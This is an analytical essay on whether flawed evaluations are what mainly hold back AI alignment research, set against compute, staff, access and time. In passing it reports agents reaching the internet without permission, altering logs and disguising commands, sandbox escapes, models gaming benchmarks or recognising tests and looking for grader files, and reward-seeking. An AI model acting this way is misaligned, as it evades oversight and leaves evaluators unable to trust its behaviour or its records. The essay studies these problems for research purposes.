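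In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices that apply to isolation failures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they cover incidents and near-misses in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should share such events with the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. If OpenAI had followed this advice when its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, outsiders might have learned of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

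### Which faults would survive full disclosure

Disclosure would help readers most when they compare scores from different setups. If two leaderboards published their memory limits, scaffolds and number of runs, readers could see when a three-point gap means little. Scores would still vary randomly, but the error bars would show by how much.

Disclosure would make the grading errors, flawed tasks and framework bugs easier to find, but it would not remove them. HAL had already published its trajectories, and its errors remained until Liu replayed the tool calls. SWE-bench Verified's issues and tests were public for about a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit. A record of the Inspect version helps researchers identify affected results only after someone has found the bug.

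A specification can also be wrong. Anthropic's would have stated that its cyber exercises had no internet access, because the company believed this. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the declared configuration with independent observations, which could have exposed the open connection. This comparison would probably not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store before agents used them. Listing passed security tests would not have shown that a sandbox was secure either, since Nguyen's early sandboxes passed their own escape tests, yet further attacks found serious weaknesses in what the host computer shared with them.

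Logs may be unreliable if an agent can alter them or disguise its commands, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Gertler and colleagues want logs stored where the agent can't write to them, but acknowledge that secure storage doesn't guarantee that a recorded action is the one that took place.

Disclosure would do nothing to fix METR's lack of hard tasks, which its published intervals already show. Nor would it provide a reliable score for open-ended research, although publishing the number of attempts would help readers correct for a top result that was due to luck.

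When models recognise a test, evaluators could disclose the rate in each setup and every statement of suspicion and still not know what a model believed if it voiced no suspicion. Publishing the test in detail could also make it easier for later models to recognise, just as the ExploitGym paper led OpenAI's agents to expect a check on their trajectories.

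## Whether measurement is what holds alignment research back

Faulty tests make alignment research harder, but so do expensive computers, a shortage of trained researchers and secrecy at AI companies. Measurement is the main constraint only if improving it would speed progress more than an equal improvement in any of the others. The most practical way to equate these improvements is by cost, comparing how much progress another million dollars would bring in each area.

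### A difficulty and a binding constraint

Suppose a laboratory tries 20 new alignment methods a year. One in ten works, and the laboratory's tests detect half of those that work. The number of useful methods it finds is

methods tried × share that work × share of working methods detected = 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 a year

The laboratory now has a million dollars to spend, and its options look like this:

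| Use of the money | What it changes | Useful methods found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests | Detection rises from 50% to 80% | 1.6 |
| More computing power | Methods tried rise from 20 to 40 | 2.0 |
| Researchers with better ideas | Share that work rises from 10% to 15% | 1.5 |

Computing power is the binding constraint, even though the tests miss half of the good methods. If chips became more expensive and the same million paid for only eight more methods, spending it on computing power would yield 1.4 a year. Testing would then be the binding constraint, although the tests would be no worse than before. A list of the instruments' faults is therefore not enough to identify the binding constraint without a rough idea of what the alternatives cost.

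Detection can't exceed 100%, so perfect tests would only double this laboratory's progress. But if a failure has no valid test, the last factor in the formula is zero, and more computing power or better ideas won't produce a method that anyone knows to work. Measurement can therefore be the main limit on a laboratory's progress against one kind of failure and a minor one for another.

### The argument for measurement

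The case for putting measurement first has three premises:

1. Empirical alignment research advances by comparing methods on measured outcomes.
2. Present instruments often cannot resolve the differences that matter.
3. Better instruments would help more than anything else of equal cost.

The premise that the instruments are poor has the most defenders. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) called evaluation "much more an art than a science" and cited a study in which small changes to prompt formatting moved scores by up to 76 percentage points. It compared the field to early twentieth-century aviation, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Later that year, Apollo's *The Evals Gap* argued that existing tests could only spot-check a few threats in each field of risk, and that the shortage of tests would grow as models became more capable.

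Both essays were mainly about decisions, such as whether a company may release a model, and said little about the pace of alignment research. The difference matters because a test too crude to justify delaying a billion-dollar product might still show a researcher which of two training methods is better.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. A researcher who can't tell a better-aligned model from one that has learned to game the benchmark doesn't know whether an alignment method works.

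Defenders of the premise about equal cost are harder to find. *To Be or to Game*, an undated personal blog post by l3ragio, states the conclusion outright: "Evals are the bottleneck of AI safety, and the field knows it." Its reasons are that the range of possible situations is infinite and that a model can game its evaluator. These are good reasons to think evaluation is hard, but they don't show that it is scarcer than the alternatives, as a bottleneck has to be. Apollo called closing the gap an urgent priority, which is also weaker than claiming that the money would do less good anywhere else.

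### Research that does not depend on agent tests

Some alignment research needs no agent tests. Debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, began in 2018 as a largely theoretical proposal, which its inventors analyzed using ideas from the theory of computation. Some interpretability research doesn't need agent tests either. If a researcher thinks she has found the part of a network that adds two numbers, she can alter that part and see whether the sums change, without a sandbox or a simulated customer.

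Defenders of the argument can reply that researchers eventually have to test this work. A proof that debate rewards honesty depends on assumptions about judges and models, and someone has to test whether those assumptions hold. Researchers also have to check a probe for evaluation awareness against known cases.

The reply is correct about the final step, but a poor final step limits progress only if enough ideas reach it. If theorists have not yet worked out what an honest answer is when the judge can't follow the argument, better harnesses won't speed them up. So the premise holds for research that trains and compares models, but anyone who thinks alignment mainly needs new theory can reject the argument here.

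### Large effects and rare failures

The usual objection to the second premise is that large effects can be detected even with noisy measurements. A few dozen scenarios are enough to detect a forty-point improvement, so researchers could ignore small gains and look for big ones.

One problem with this strategy is that it can miss small gains that add up. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios, and each of ten changes to its training removes a tenth of the misbehaviour that remains. Together they bring the rate down to 7%. But the first change only lowers it from 20% to 18%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a single run of a 500-scenario test. A laboratory that keeps only the changes it can detect might throw away all ten.

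Safety also depends on rare failures. Apollo wanted a mature field to be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome has less than one chance in 10,000 under normal use. If an agent behaves well in all n independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, so this claim needs 30,000 runs without a failure. A well-funded laboratory can pay for that many runs, but it is much harder to make them resemble normal use and to stop the model from treating them as a test.

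Even a large effect can mislead if the test is invalid. According to a summary on Apollo Research's website, visible misbehaviour is declining in leading models, which could mean that they are becoming better aligned or that they are getting better at doing whatever they think their grader rewards. Running the same tests more times would not show which explanation is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which Apollo published in July 2026, tried to measure the second tendency directly and found that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases it. If this is right, a falling rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, even when the fall is large.

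The second premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about validity than about noise. Researchers can usually reduce noise sufficiently by spending more, which brings in the first rival constraint.

### Computing power and people

More computing power lets a laboratory try more methods or test the same methods more carefully. In the earlier example, an agent team chose the best-scoring of 150 methods. The methods' true quality had a standard deviation of 4 points and each score had 3 points of noise, so the chosen method was really about 8.5 points better than average. Testing every method four times would raise that figure to about 9.9, and so would testing four times as many methods once each. Repeating the tests takes fewer resources, because every additional method needs inventing and training as well as testing.

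Trying more methods also produces more false discoveries. In the laboratory that tries 20 methods a year, 18 are worthless. If each of those has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the laboratory adopts about one worthless method for every useful one, and trying twice as many methods doubles the number of each. In safety work, having a method that people wrongly trust may be worse than having no method.

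These calculations favour measurement only where a valid test already exists and the extra precision comes from more runs. In that case the laboratory is buying computing power to measure with, so it makes little sense to treat computing power and measurement as alternatives.

A shortage of people is a stronger rival explanation. Apollo Research estimated that one good suite of tests can take a small team several months of full-time work, and it believed that all the problems it described were "solvable with more resources, people, and time". A critic could conclude that the field lacks people and time. But this doesn't refute the argument that measurement holds research back. The same team could spend those months inventing a new training method, and the question is which use of their time would speed progress more.

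The automated research on ten alignment failures gives some evidence that, at first, goes against the argument that measurement holds alignment research back. Those failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents mostly refined known techniques. The field had lacked someone to try 150 variations on each failure. For these problems, at least on small models, labour seems to have been scarcer than measurement.

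The agents have now made that labour cheap, but building a new suite of tests still takes skilled people months, and models have so far been little help in designing one. When one input becomes much cheaper, the others are more likely to limit progress. So measurement may be the main constraint on this kind of research in 2026, even if it wasn't in 2024, when Apollo made its appeals.

### Unclear concepts

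Researchers have to decide what counts as scheming or honesty before they can measure it, and a better sandbox won't fix a test that measures something narrower than intended. Apollo Research gives the example of a test for violent language that may catch the most obvious cases and miss subtler ones, yet still appear to measure violent language in general.

The claim that measurement holds alignment research back is more useful if "measurement" means harnesses, sandboxes, tasks and graders. It is then a definite claim about where money should go, and unclear concepts are a competing explanation for what holds the field back. Defenders of the claim can answer that defining a quantity is part of measuring it, and scientists in other fields would mostly agree. But if "measurement" covers every question about what alignment is and how to recognise it, nearly all of the field's open problems are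 measurement problems. The claim is then harder to dispute, but it gives a funder no reason to choose engineers over philosophers.

The narrow version of the claim that measurement holds alignment research back is more plausible for some failures than for others. People largely agree on what it means for an agent to break into a stranger's computer, so tests of that behaviour mainly need to be realistic and contained. What counts as sycophancy is a matter of judgement, so running more sandbox containers won't settle it.

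### Access to the systems that matter

Many of the most capable systems exist only inside companies, out of reach of outside researchers. Infobae (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study concerned the growth of capabilities, not alignment, but it shows how much access can matter because it provides a direct comparison between what insiders and outsiders can learn.

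The evidence METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's list, which the newsletter thezvi reproduces. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In thezvi's view, someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. As METR received more detailed information, it changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress.

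Access also changed METR's view of Anthropic's public statements. METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

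Other people can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

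Unlike computing power, access for outside evaluators costs little money. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The main risk for the company is what a rival might learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of information the company can't share publicly. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders have to take on trust.

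Per dollar, access to models could well help alignment research more than better measurement would. Six desks and laptops cost far less than a new suite of long tasks. But the METR team is there to assess risk, and the arrangement does not let a university group try out an alignment method on an unreleased model. That kind of access would speed up alignment research most directly.

Even with access to Anthropic's records, METR could not estimate the acceleration precisely, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. On average, they rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its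 own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

For outside researchers, access to models is probably scarcer than good measurement, and they can't learn anything about a model they can't run, however good their test is. Measurement is much more likely to be what holds research back inside the companies. Anthropic's employees, for example, have the models and still can't say how much AI is speeding up their work.

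### Time, and systems that do not exist yet

If progress has doubled in speed, as METR's estimate suggests, models advance by what used to be a year's worth in the six months a team might take to build a test. Slowing development to its old pace would help that team as much as halving the time it needs, and would also help nearly everyone else in alignment research, including theorists. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders want to slow development as a whole.

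Extra time might therefore help alignment research more than easing any other constraint. But it would cost the companies far more in lost revenue than any test suite would cost, so it could still help less per dollar. People who care mainly about the risk may object to counting lost revenue, since it is not a cost to alignment research.

According to Infobae, METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributes roughly 80% of it, with much uncertainty, to the use of AI. This suggests that a shortage of research labour had been holding back capabilities work and that agents relieved it. Alignment researchers can use the same agents, but so far the agents do well mainly where a score shows whether they have succeeded. If capabilities research has more such scores, automation will widen the gap between the two fields. This is probably the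 best reason in 2026 to think that alignment research lacks tests most of all.

Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a method will work on more capable models that nobody has trained yet, and even valid tests can't measure those. *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?*, a reply to *The Evals Gap*, similarly argues that tests which only observe a model from outside can support only certain kinds of claim, and that more resources won't remove this limit. Its author doesn't work on evaluations and defers to those who do, but the argument doesn't depend on expertise. A thousand well-behaved runs are evidence about similar runs, and a much more capable model may face choices that never came up in them.

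One reply is that people make such predictions all the time and can check their accuracy. Researchers could develop a method on small models, predict its effect on larger ones, and measure the error. If the errors stayed small over several generations of models, the next prediction would deserve some trust, though never complete trust. Every step requires accurate measurement, so doubt about future systems makes good instruments more valuable, even though it also limits what they can show.

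### What funders and researchers ask for

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, appears to consider good evaluations scarce. In a call to researchers, it warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It has less at stake in this judgement than Apollo, whose main work is evaluation. But the call was about measuring what models can do, which matters more for release decisions than for comparing alignment methods. It also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thinks evaluation needs money more than other fields do.

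Apollo Research suggests that evaluation might be underfunded because most testing depends on voluntary commitments, which give companies little incentive to pay for it. Apollo also estimated that running tests may take only about a tenth of the total effort, so a funder who pays only for runs leaves most of the work unfunded. If both points still hold, an additional dollar may achieve more when spent on building tests than on training methods, which companies have commercial reasons to develop anyway.

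Some improvements in measurement may cost very little. Evaluation researchers who answered Apollo's first essay in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported a science of evaluation but warned against reinventing existing methods. METR's time horizon avoided this by adapting a method that exam designers had used for decades. Under the definition by cost, cheap improvements strengthen the claim that measurement comes first, at least until researchers have made them.

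No one seems to have systematically surveyed safety researchers about what limits their work. Apollo reported a consensus in the field that tests cover too few risks, but based this on conversations rather than structured interviews. A survey might not be reliable anyway. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Open Philanthropy mentions a 2023 survey in which experts' median dates for two forms of full automation were 72 years apart, so small differences in a question can change the answers a great deal.

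Records of what delays experiments would be better evidence than opinions. For each delayed experiment, laboratories could note whether it was waiting for a free processor, a colleague, permission to use a model, or a way to tell whether the result was real. A year of such notes from several laboratories would show which shortage is most common, but not what relieving it would require.

### The comparison with molecular biology

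Scientists have sometimes had to wait for a tool. By the late 1960s, molecular biologists knew that genes consist of DNA and had worked out the code by which cells translate it into proteins, but they had no good way to isolate a single gene from a long DNA molecule. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria produce, made this possible by cutting DNA at particular short sequences. In 1971, Kathleen Danna and Daniel Nathans used one to cut the DNA of a monkey virus called SV40 into 11 fragments, and biologists could then study what each fragment did. In 1977, two groups published practical methods for reading the sequence of DNA.

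Sickle-cell disease shows how long a problem could go unsolved for lack of a way to measure it. In the 1950s, Vernon Ingram traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the blood protein haemoglobin. Doctors could not diagnose it from fetal DNA until 1978, when Yuet Wai Kan and Andrée Dozy did so with a restriction enzyme. For most of those two decades, more money for clinics would not have helped, because the detection term in the formula was zero.

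Some alignment questions remain open because researchers lack an instrument to answer them. For example, they cannot determine whether a model that behaves well in a test is honest or has silently recognised the test. Apollo's work on reward-seeking suggests that a new measure can quickly answer a question people were already asking.

Other open questions don't require new tools. Researchers could find out whether the fixes for the ten alignment failures last after heavy training on other tasks by doing that training and rerunning the existing tests, which would take computing power and a few weeks of work. Only some of the backlog therefore depends on better instruments, and nobody has counted how much.

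The comparison also fails in ways that lower the expected benefit of new instruments. Unlike a virus, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Hobbhahn described this evaluation awareness as a growing problem and reported in the same talk that models search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Biologists could also check their new tool independently, because the lengths of the fragments had to add up to the length of the whole molecule. Researchers who build a detector for models that recognise tests without revealing it have no such total to check its results against.

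Nathans could also study the same virus for years, and his group's 1973 map of its DNA still described it a decade later. At Anthropic, by contrast, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A test that suits one of them may be too easy for the next, or may turn up in its training data. Alignment tests therefore lose their value much faster than restriction enzymes did, and funders have to keep paying for new ones. This is a reason to prioritise spending on things that outlast a generation of models, such as shared harnesses, methods for checking graders and tools for reading trajectories, over any particular set of tasks.

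Restriction enzymes were discovered through basic research, not through an attempt to build an instrument. Werner Arber and others were trying to understand why some viruses that grew well in one strain of bacteria failed in another, and the enzymes turned out to be the explanation. If the missing instrument for alignment is a way to read what a model believes, it may likewise come from basic research into how neural networks work. A funder who gave money only to evaluations would not support that research.
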